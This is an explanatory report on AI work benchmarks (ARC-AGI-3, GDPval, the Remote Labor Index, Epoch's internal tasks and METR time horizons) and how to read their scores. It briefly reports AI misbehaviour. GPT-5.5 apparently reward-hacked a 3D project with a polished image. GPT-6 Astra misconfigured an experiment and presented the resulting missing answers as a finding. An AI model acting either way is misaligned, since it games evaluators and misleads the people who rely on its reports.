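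Using the same harness for every model can also favor some models over others. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT and Gemini models, unlike the others, had been replying with an action but no notes. The original instructions only hinted that notes would help, so ARC Prize revised them to invite notes explicitly. It did not retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost an estimated $40,000. GPT-5.5's score of 0.43% dates from before the change, so part of the later improvement in OpenAI's scores may come from clearer instructions.

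In his response to OpenAI, reported by The Decoder, Chollet ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge about the benchmark format". He accepted general-purpose settings that are open to all API users and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He said that using different settings for different developers creates "a potential parity issue", but he considers this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize's current testing policy follows this approach by labelling and reporting results for the two harnesses separately, which settles most of the dispute because the two sides were answering different questions.

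The line is harder to draw for agent kits, which developers use to build many kinds of agent. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a run of the Strands open-source kit with Claude Opus 5 and compares the result with the model's official score of 30.16%. The agent could run code and search files. Its memory followed the method in *PRO-LONG* (2026), in which the harness writes every observation, action and outcome to a log that the model searches with code. The kit is general-purpose, but the version in this test saves the game board to a file and tells the agent the benchmark's action names. That builds in knowledge of the benchmark's format, so this version probably falls on the wrong side of Chollet's line.

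The tasks also differed. Strands Agents ran 25 games, which is the size of the public set, while the 30.16% score comes from the 55 semi-private games, without those tools. ARC Prize's technical report describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones, but its testing policy describes them as harder. The Standard-harness scores support the technical report, at least for weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games and about 1.5% on the semi-private ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% and 7.8%.

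The 99.95% score is good evidence that Opus 5 can master the public games when it can write its own tools, and it wrote 734 scripts to do so. But we can't attribute the 70-point difference to the harness alone. NVIDIA compares its AVO agent system, which reached 100% with the same model, to a similar 30% baseline, so that comparison needs the same check.

### What to read beside a score

A practitioner should first find out what the harness kept, how it handled old turns and which tools it provided. ARC Prize's official tests allow no code execution or web search by default, so a company whose agent will have both can expect different results. If a model has two scores, the one from the harness more like the company's own is more useful.

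A company should look at scores from a reasoning effort that it can buy and would pay for. According to TNW, OpenAI revised Sol's score on a security benchmark from 5.5% to 11.5% after Astra's launch, and the higher figure came from an effort level that OpenAI doesn't sell. TNW also reports that OpenAI's draft announcement gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while the published post gave 99.99%. ARC Prize's table has 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the better run. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves. The difference on ARC-AGI-3 amounts to less than one game, but on another benchmark it could decide the ranking.

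The number of attempts matters for the same reason. ARC Prize reports a single run at each setting, so small differences may be luck. The agent may also have made earlier attempts. Agno's *arc agi arcade*, another agent project, discloses that its 100% runs on the public games used lessons saved from earlier runs. That may be realistic for a company whose agent does the same job every day, but it no longer tests how well the agent handles something new.

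Finally, the reported cost should cover the whole run. ARC Prize calculates it from the retail prices a customer would pay. Its policy caps a run at $10,000, yet every Astra run in the table cost more, so a reader can't assume that all models had the same budget. The price per token is a poor predictor of the total cost, because a model that keeps losing track of its task uses more tokens. At medium effort, Astra cost two and a half times as much in the Standard harness as in the Provider Adapter, and scored 60 points lower.

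## GDPval: single work products compared with a professional's

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, tests professional knowledge, which ARC-AGI's designers removed from their puzzles and games. In each task, a model produces its own version of something a professional has already made, such as a budget spreadsheet or a slide deck. Other professionals in the same occupation then judge whether the model's version is better, worse or equally good.

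### How OpenAI built the tasks

GDPval is named after gross domestic product. Patwardhan and colleagues, the OpenAI team behind the benchmark, began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP: real estate, government, manufacturing, professional services, health care, finance, retail, wholesale and information. In each sector they chose the five mostly digital occupations with the largest total pay, except in retail, which has only four. Workers in these 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

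The team used O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the tasks in each occupation, to decide which occupations were mostly digital. GPT-4o labelled every task as digital or manual, and an occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the work. This test was generous because the prompt offered only "manual/physical" and "digital/knowledge work" as labels, so answering the telephone counted as digital. Registered nurses scored 81%, concierges 71%, and counter and rental clerks 64%.

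The task writers had worked in their occupations for at least four years, and 14 on average. OpenAI accepted about one applicant in ten. Writers based their tasks on their own past work and supplied a brief, any reference files and a finished work product, which the paper calls a deliverable. Every task then went through at least three human reviews.

The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and the public set has 220, five for each. Half of the public tasks take a professional five hours or less, and the longest takes 100 hours. The paper gives the average as about seven hours in the main text and 9.5 in an appendix, so claims about the length of a typical GDPval task depend on which figure is used.

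### One task from brief to verdict

A conference poster by Patwardhan and colleagues shows a task for a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The club lets new and prospective members stay on the property while they buy or build a house there. The task is to make a PDF that explains to the concierge team, step by step, how to enter a reservation for one of these stays. The PDF should include screenshots and the club's branding, and work in print and on screen.

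The brief comes with two Word files, one listing the steps and the other containing the screenshots. The model has to read both, match the screenshots to the steps and lay out the document. It gets one attempt and can't ask the club anything. It works from the screenshots and never uses the reservation software itself.

A grader from the same occupation then receives the brief, the two Word files and two unlabelled PDFs, one from the model and one from the professional. The grader chooses the PDF that better meets the request, or calls a tie, and explains why in writing. The team removed model names from the files but did not change the style, so some graders may have guessed which PDF came from the model. Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

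In the first round of testing, each model received nine verdicts per task (three samples, each judged by three graders). Suppose that for the concierge task the graders preferred the model's PDF three times, preferred the professional's four times and called two ties. The model would have won 33% of the comparisons, and its win-or-tie rate would be 56%.

### What the win-or-tie rate measures

The win-or-tie rate counts a tie as a full win, which can change the headline a great deal. Take 100 comparisons in which the model wins 40, ties 30 and loses 30:

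| How ties count | Model's score | Professional's score |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 40% | 30% |
| As half a win | 55% | 45% |
| As a full win | 70% | 60% |

All three rows describe the same verdicts. If a tie counts as a full win for each side, both sides score above 50%, so a headline writer could truthfully report either that the model matched or beat the professional 70% of the time or that the professional matched or beat the model 60% of the time.

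News reports often omit this distinction. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* described Claude Opus 4.1's first score of 47.6% as the share of cases in which the AI did better than the expert, but that score also includes ties.

Parity means that graders prefer the model's work as often as the professional's. If *t* is the share of ties, a model at parity has a win-or-tie rate of (1 + *t*)/2, which is 50% with no ties and 60% with 20% ties. The poster's 50% parity line is therefore too lenient for scores that include ties. This matters most for scores slightly above 50%. GPT-5.5 later scored 84.9%, so it lost 15.1% of comparisons and was above parity unless about 70% of the verdicts were ties.

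A score of 50% reflects preferences between finished documents, not the share of a job or of its tasks that a model can do. A model with that score might produce a usable draft nearly every time and lose only on polish, or it might produce excellent work half the time and rubbish the other half. In the second case, someone has to check all of the work to find the good half.

Patwardhan and colleagues asked new graders to rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the professional's. The graders most often found the work acceptable but weaker. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category for work that would do real harm, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. GPT-5 lost roughly 61% of its comparisons, so if none of its winning or tied work was unfit for use, about 18% of all its deliverables were unfit and a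 little under 2% were dangerous.

### How far the graders agree

In the same exercise, 23% of the ratings disagreed with the original verdict and put GPT-5's work ahead. The paper also measures disagreement directly. A verdict counts as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders of the same deliverable with verdicts H₁ and H₂:

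agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Two graders score 1 if they choose the same side, 0 if they choose opposite sides, and 0.5 if one picks a winner and the other calls a tie. Human graders averaged 71%. Picking winners at random, with no ties, would average 50%, so professionals agree more than chance would produce but still differ often. This is unsurprising for work such as a branded PDF, where two competent people can want different things.

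A single verdict is therefore weak evidence, but a model's overall score in the first round was the average of 1,980 verdicts, nine on each of 220 tasks. For a score of 47.6%, the standard error is between 1.1 and 3.4 percentage points, and it is larger when the nine verdicts on a task tend to be similar. More graders could reduce the error only to a limit set by the number of tasks.

OpenAI also built an automatic grader from GPT-5. It agreed with human graders 66% of the time, while humans agreed with each other 71% of the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so the grader's agreement was 16 points above chance and the humans' was 21. By that measure the grader did about three-quarters as well as humans, though the paper describes the gap as only five points. The grader also agreed less with people when it judged OpenAI's stronger models, which fits other research showing that models tend to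 favour their own output. It could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks. OpenAI recommends human graders and offers the automatic one as a cheaper, experimental substitute.

### The first results

In the first results, from autumn 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6%. GPT-5 had 38.8% and OpenAI's o3 had 34.1%, both at high reasoning effort. In the first version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote that model deliverables matched or beat the professionals' in "just over half" of the tasks. They corrected this to "just under half" in the revised version, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

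Scores varied widely by file type. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), citing a chart in the paper, reports that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 48% on PowerPoint files, 46% on PDFs and 45% on Excel files, but only 14% on plain text. GPT-5 scored 36% on Excel files and 22% on plain text. The low plain-text scores seem odd at first, because language models produce plain text most naturally.

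The Decoder suggests that neat layout impresses graders even when the content is no better, and that plain text removes this advantage. Patwardhan and colleagues note that the plain-text tasks come from different occupations and involve different kinds of work, so they may be harder for models. One of their experiments gives the layout explanation some support. They told GPT-5 to convert its files to images and check them for visual faults. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, the share of its PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and its win rate rose by five points. But the same prompt also told GPT-5 to check its work for correctness and write concisely, so the gain didn't come from appearance alone.

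PDFs, Excel files and files that The Decoder classes as "other" make up more than 80% of GDPval's deliverables, so a company that wants a model to write plain emails should not rely on the overall GDPval score.

The graders' written reasons show where the models failed. OpenAI used a model to sort them into types of error, and the table below adds these up into three groups, as shares of all samples:

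| Reason | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not follow the instructions | 8.5% | 10.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |
| Broken formatting or unusable files | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Failures to follow instructions include leaving out a requested file, omitting required content and delivering the wrong format. Gemini and Grok often produced text promising a file but no file. In this table, GPT-5's failures to follow instructions are nearly twice as common as its formatting problems, although the first version of the paper said that it lost mainly because of formatting.

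The low rates of factual error are less reassuring than they look, because they cover only errors that a grader noticed and mentioned. A grader who spends an hour or two on work that took a professional most of a day won't check every figure. GPT-5 also lost about 61% of its comparisons, but the three groups add up to only 18% of its samples. In most of its losses, the grader either gave no clear reason or just found the professional's version better.

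Models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. The best models nearly matched professionals in government, retail and wholesale work, but every model did poorly in some other sectors. More reasoning effort helped a little, raising scores by at most 6.1 points for GPT-5 and 4.3 for o3.

### Speed and cost

The models' huge advantage in speed and cost depends on leaving out human review. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated what would happen if an expert reviewed each deliverable and redid the task whenever the model's work fell short:

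| Model | Faster, no review | Faster, with review | Cheaper, no review | Cheaper, with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90× | 1.12× | 474× | 1.18× |
| o3 | 161× | 1.08× | 480× | 1.13× |
| GPT-4o | 327× | 0.87× | 5,172× | 0.90× |

With review, nearly all of the advantage disappeared, and using GPT-4o was slower and more expensive than not using AI. GPT-5's advantage grew when the expert could ask it for new versions until one was good enough, making the work 1.39 times faster and 1.63 times cheaper.

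These figures are estimated from average times and wages, not observed in a workplace. They leave out the cost of a catastrophic mistake, which makes the models look better. They also leave out the time someone would normally spend reviewing the professional's work, which makes the models look worse. The figures are for 2025 models, and a professional would have to redo fewer tasks for a model that wins more often.

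### Scores since then

OpenAI's scores for the best models rose quickly after the first results:

| Published | Model | Win-or-tie rate |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 | 38.8% |
| Autumn 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 70.9% |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

Aman Arora's review of GDPval (2025) calls the 70.9% a win rate, but it probably includes ties, as the other figures do. In the ICLR poster's updated results, the best model scores roughly 74%, counting ties.

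Grader disagreement is too small to explain the rise, but contamination is harder to rule out. OpenAI published the briefs and reference files for the 220 tasks behind the first results, so developers of later models could have trained on them or on similar work.

OpenAI may also have stopped publishing GDPval scores. EconoTimes (2026) reports that its announcement of GPT-6 Astra didn't include one. OpenAI may have left out a disappointing result, or it may have decided that the test was no longer very informative. There was little room left for improvement, because GPT-5.5 already lost only 15% of comparisons and graders often disagree. Either way, a buyer can't assume that Astra would score above GPT-5.5's 84.9%.

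### Artificial Analysis's version

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, runs its own version of the benchmark, called GDPval-AA. It uses the 220 public tasks, but AI judges replace the professionals and compare one model's work with another's rather than with a human's. According to its methodology page, every model currently works in the same harness, with web search, a tool for running code and up to 250 turns. One of three judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5) then picks the better of two anonymous submissions, and a tie counts as half a win for each.

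The results become Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. In the usual formula, a model with rating A has this expected score against a model with rating B:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Only differences between ratings matter, so the testers have to fix one point on the scale, and Artificial Analysis has changed that point more than once. The *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* ranked GPT-5.4 first in March 2026, with a rating of 1667. In June the company set human work at 1000, and on that scale Artificial Analysis (2026) rated the newer GPT-5.5 at 1531. Someone who compared the two ratings would wrongly conclude that OpenAI's models had got worse. The current version uses a DeepSeek model, set at 1600, as its fixed point.

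The judges have also changed. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, the original version used Gemini 3 Pro as its only judge. Using a panel of models from three developers makes the ranking less likely to depend on one model's preferences, but it doesn't remove any preference that the AI judges share.

The June ratings suggest that they may share one. By the usual formula, a model rated 1531 should score more than 95% against human work rated 1000. In OpenAI's own results, GPT-5.5 scored 84.9%, even with every tie counted as a full win. The gap could come from the different harness, or from extrapolating the distance to the human rating, since most comparisons are between models. It could also arise because AI judges rate AI work more highly than professionals do. GDPval-AA is therefore better evidence about which model is ahead than about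 how models compare with people.

Even the ranking doesn't clearly separate the top models. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* listed Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1866, Meta's Muse Wonder Full second at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro third at 1856. No OpenAI model was among the first fifteen entries. Each rating has a 95% interval of about ±25 points, and a nine-point lead means an expected score of only about 51% in a head-to-head comparison. A buyer can therefore treat the top three as equal and choose on price or on a trial with the company's own documents.

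In June, GDPval-AA had the largest weight in Artificial Analysis's overall index of model intelligence, at 20%. The company has since removed it and now gives the largest share of the index's knowledge-work category to a private test built around projects that last several weeks.

### From a deliverable to an occupation

GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% does not necessarily mean that models can now do the 44 occupations. One might argue that they can, because an occupation is a collection of tasks, GDPval's tasks are typical of these occupations, and models match professionals on them.

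The claim that the tasks are typical has decent support. Professionals gave the public tasks an average of 4.5 out of 5 for how well they represented the occupation's work. But the public set as a whole touches only 208 of the 1,470 tasks that O\*NET lists for these occupations, or about 14%. Coverage is much higher at a coarser level. The set covers 26 of O\*NET's 41 general work activities, which is the basis for the paper's claim to cover the majority of them.

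The tasks GDPval leaves out also differ systematically from those it includes. Patwardhan and colleagues state that it excludes manual work, communication between people, and tasks that involve proprietary software, personal data or a lot of unwritten knowledge. These exclusions can cover most of an occupation's work. For example, O\*NET lists 16 tasks for counter and rental clerks, and the paper gives each a weight. Only about four mainly produce a figure, a form or a record: computing charges, preparing rental forms, recording transactions and managing reservations. Together they have about a quarter of the weight. The rest is mostly talking to customers and handling the goods.

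Lawyers and accountants are much better candidates, since GPT-4o classed all of their work as digital. The complete brief is a bigger problem for them, because the task writer has already worked out what the client needs and collected the right files. The team tested the effect of giving less context by cutting the briefs to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Newer models may cope better, but the standard tasks don't test this.

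Some features of the test put the models at a disadvantage. GDPval allows one attempt, whereas a real user can point out an error and ask for another version. The professional who wrote the brief also produced the competing deliverable, and may have known more about what a good answer looked like than the brief stated. So GDPval could understate how useful a model is to a lawyer working with it and still overstate how close the model is to replacing the lawyer.

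Patwardhan and colleagues reject drawing conclusions about whole occupations from GDPval. They warn against premature claims about job replacement and write that the results should not inform decisions about hiring, firing or pay. Tests that use whole freelance projects, such as the Remote Labor Index, or an employer's own tasks, such as one by Epoch AI, come closer to what a job requires.

A high GDPval score is good evidence that a model's draft will be worth reading if a company can write a complete brief, attach the right files and have a qualified person check the result. The team that wants to automate its customer contracts could expect a competent first draft from a model like GPT-5.5, but it would still need someone to speak to the customer, settle the terms and notice when the customer has asked for the wrong kind of contract.

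## Whole freelance projects and an employer's own tasks

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of its GDPval comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, which also compares AI work with a professional's, it succeeded on 6.3% of projects. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested newer models on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for employees on any task. The results differ because the three tests cover different kinds of work and define success differently.

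### Freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) recruited 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work. The final set has 240 projects, most of them from these freelancers. Each consists of a brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The mean was 28.9 hours because some projects took over 100 hours.

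The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, including architecture, product design, animation, audio production, game development and data analysis. In one, a client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut centre stone, plus photorealistic pictures of it in rose and yellow gold. The researchers left out jobs that involve talking to the client, such as tutoring, and jobs that involve a team, such as project management. They also left out work that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming.

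Evaluators compare the model's files with the professional's and choose one of three verdicts:

1. The model's work doesn't satisfy the brief as well, or is so much worse that a reasonable client would reject it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the second standard and is better overall.

Three evaluators judge each project, and the majority decides. The main figure, the automation rate, is the share of projects with a verdict of 2 or 3.

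This rule resembles GDPval's win-or-tie rate but is more lenient in one way. Work that satisfies the brief but looks slightly less polished can still earn a 2, whereas a GDPval grader who slightly prefers the professional's version records a loss. So the scoring rule probably doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 did so much worse here, and project length apparently doesn't either. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety's July 2026 update, found that models succeeded about as often on long projects as on short ones. They failed at some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, and finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. The likelier explanation is the kind of work. Most GDPval tasks end in a document or a spreadsheet, while many freelance projects require a model to operate design software and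 check how the result looks or sounds.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the work failed, so high agreement was likely even if their judgments were poor. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers expected agreement to fall as AI work became more complex. Evaluators spent an average of only 11.4 minutes on each verdict, so they could miss a flaw deep inside a 3D file. Such misses matter more now that models produce work that looks plausible.

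### The rise from 2.5% to 41.3%

The best agent at launch, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Those projects were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the set's total value of $143,991.

Many of the early failures were basic. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI deliverables, missing parts in 36%, corrupt or unusable files in 18% and inconsistencies in 15% (one deliverable could have several faults). In one project, the client wanted an eight-minute video and the AI produced eight seconds. In another, a house changed its appearance from one 3D view to the next. The successes were mostly sound effects, audio mixing, logos, advertisements, written reports and code for interactive charts.

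By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, and some of its failures took expertise to spot. Its engagement ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs were too crude for professional work. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. This looks like reward hacking, and an evaluator could catch it only by opening the 3D file.

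The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models. The judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the human figure, and gave Claude Opus 4.8 18.8%, compared with 8.3% from human judges. But it ranked the models in nearly the right order. The same may be true of GDPval-AA's AI judges.

Part of the improvement up to July probably came from the harness. The Center for AI Safety ran the newer models on a full desktop with over 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised each deliverable, and the first revised it until the second accepted it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. If every Fable 5 run had used its whole budget, each success would have cost $150 / 0.158, or about $950, nearly five times the median freelance price. Most runs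 cost less than the limit, but a customer would still pay for the failures.

In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announcement reported that the model scored 41.3% at high reasoning effort, or 99 of the 240 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%, a difference of one project. The 95% interval for Fable 5.2 is about 35% to 47%, so its lead is too large to be an accident of which projects the test included.

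According to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report, the Center for AI Safety says that the top score doubles every three months and that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. That rate fits the past year but can't continue for long, because one more doubling would bring the score to 83% and a second would take it past 100%. The prediction about all remote work needs other evidence, because the index leaves out client conversations and teamwork. The news report describes the hardest remaining projects as those with many files that must be consistent with each other, such as the drawings and 3D model of a house.

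### Epoch AI's own tasks

A freelance brief already contains most of what a worker needs to know. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index and GDPval for Epoch AI and concluded that the tasks in both are well defined and fairly self-contained. They expect AI that improves on these tests to become more useful in practice, but don't think a high score would show that it can do a whole digital job.

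Epoch then tested models on work that its staff do regularly. In the first round, in October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model received its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

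Epoch scored the work against the requirements it would apply to an employee. A model's score is the share of these requirements its work met, and 100% means Epoch would be content to automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that "a 65% score is still a failed task", because Epoch would have rejected such work from a person or sent it back for revision.

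While running a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. A reader who trusted the report would have learned something false, no matter how many other requirements it met. Fable 5.1 had trouble with taste. It produced a cluttered chart even after seeing many examples of Epoch's graphic style, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one.

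*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a further round in November, again with six models and grading by hand. No model met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre, so Epoch could get useful work from them if it checked the results as it would a contractor's.

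On research tasks, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. The Center for AI Safety had noticed similar overconfidence, so it added a separate critic to its harness. If a company has a model approve the model's own drafts, it is likely to approve too many.

Models passed none of the tasks partly because of how Epoch selected them. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task in October because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing tasks that models can do, the remaining ones will always make AI look unready. The standard is also strict for a single attempt, since a capable new employee who couldn't ask questions might miss a few requirements too. And the set has only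 about 11 tasks, all from one research group, so the results are much better evidence of what Epoch can automate than of what a law firm can.

### Preference, average grade and acceptance

The three tests differ in nearly every part of their design:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Epoch's own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | One work product | A whole freelance project | A regular task at Epoch |
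| Reference standard | A professional's version | A freelancer's version | Epoch's requirements for an employee |
| Who judges | Professionals in the same occupation | Three evaluators, by majority | Graders working by hand |
| Context supplied | A full brief and reference files | A full brief and input files | About what a new employee gets |
| What counts as success | Graders prefer the model's work or call a tie | It satisfies the brief as well, and a reasonable client would accept it | It meets every requirement |
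| Headline figure | Share of comparisons | Share of projects | Average share of requirements met |

The last two rows can produce very different numbers even when the work is the same. Suppose that the team with the customer contracts has a model draft five of them. A lawyer checks each draft against 20 requirements, a second lawyer compares it with a human colleague's draft of the same contract, and the head of the team decides whether it could go to the customer unchanged. The results are invented:

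| Draft | Requirements met | Preferred draft | Main fault | Fit to send? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 20 | Model's | None | Yes |
| B | 19 of 20 | Model's | Liability cap is missing a zero | No |
| C | 18 of 20 | Tie | Wrong delivery date | No |
| D | 17 of 20 | Colleague's | Three clauses missing | No |
| E | 16 of 20 | Colleague's | Prices contradict the quotation | No |

The average grade is 90%, the win-or-tie rate is 60% and the acceptance rate is 20%. Draft B accounts for much of the difference between these figures. It meets 95% of the requirements, and the second lawyer may prefer it because the colleague's draft was badly organised, but it is not fit to send.

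A model's average can be much higher than its acceptance rate. If a model meets each of *k* requirements independently with probability *p*, its chance of meeting them all is *p*ᵏ. With 20 requirements, that chance is about 2% when *p* is 82%, Fable 5.2's average in Epoch's November round, and about 54% when *p* is 97%. Real faults tend to cluster in the same pieces of work, so flawless results would be more common than this at a given average. Even so, a fairly small rise in quality can turn a model that almost never produces acceptable work into one that often does. This may partly explain why Fable 5.2 scored more than twice Fable 5.1's 17.9% on the Remote Labor Index.

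If a lawyer will read every contract, all five drafts could save time, and the average grade gives a rough idea of how much is left to fix. If the company wants to send contracts without reading them, the acceptance rate matters most, and here four out of five customers would receive a faulty contract.

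## METR's time horizon: task difficulty measured in human hours

METR expresses an AI agent's ability as a time horizon, a length of task in human working time. This relies on agents succeeding less often as tasks take people longer, which holds for the software, machine-learning and security tasks METR tests. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in average success rates. On the Remote Labor Index, by contrast, models succeeded about as often on long projects as on short ones.

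Human time puts very different tasks on one scale, which *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes as a common currency. The scale has no maximum, whereas a percentage score stops at 100%. It covers GPT-2, which had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, and current models, which have horizons of about a working week. But any set of tasks has a longest task, and the horizons of the best models keep reaching its length.

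### From tasks to a time horizon

METR begins with tasks whose results a program can check. The original suite had 170, from three sources. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. METR wrote the other 66 itself. They are single steps of a programmer's work, lasting 1 to 30 seconds, and they make it possible to measure models from before 2023. The paper gives these examples:

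| Task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Choose which of four files is a shell script | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a script that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster | 8 hours |

METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks and times them. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives one slow worker less influence than an ordinary average would. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. If METR has no successful attempt for a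 task, a researcher estimates its length.

The original study used more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. Failed attempts don't affect a task's length, much as ARC-AGI-3's human baseline leaves out players who never finished a level. Some failures were unavoidable because the pass mark for a RE-Bench task is the average score of the people who worked on it for seven to nine hours.

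Next, each agent attempts every task several times, in a harness that gives it tools and limits its time and tokens. METR ran eight attempts per task in the original study and now runs six. Every attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. This is an S-shaped curve, which here falls from near 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones:

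p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

Here *p* is the predicted chance of success and *t* is the task's length. The fitting procedure finds the values of *h* and *β* that make the agent's actual passes and fails most likely. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope, *β*, controls how quickly success falls each time the task length doubles. (METR doesn't specify base 2, but the choice of base only changes the scale of *β*.)

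Many tasks are variations on one another, so METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 similar tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated ones.

Once *h* and *β* are known, the horizon for any success rate *p* follows:

horizon at *p* = h / 2^(ln(p/(1−p)) / β)

### GPT-5's curve

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it in August 2025. The forum user tdo (2025) gives its 80% horizon as 25 minutes in *tdko's Shortform*. These two numbers are enough to reconstruct the whole curve.

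Going from 25 minutes to 137 takes 2.454 doublings. At an 80% success rate the odds of success are four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The slope is 1.386 / 2.454, or about 0.56 per doubling, so each doubling of task length multiplies GPT-5's odds of success by about 0.57.

An eight-hour task is 1.81 doublings longer than 137 minutes. Multiplying 1.81 by 0.56 gives about 1.02, and 1 / (1 + e^1.02) is 26%. The same method gives the other predictions:

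| Human time for the task | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% |
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 30 hours | 11% |

The curve is shallow, so the horizon doesn't mark a boundary between tasks GPT-5 can do and tasks it can't. GPT-5 should fail about one in seven 15-minute tasks and pass about a quarter of eight-hour ones. Other models have shallow curves too. In the original study, 80% horizons were between a sixth and a quarter as long as 50% horizons.

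### Common misreadings

People misread these figures so often that Thomas Kwa, the original paper's first author, wrote a clarification in January 2026, which is listed in METR's *Notes*. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person, not how long an agent can work unattended. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go.

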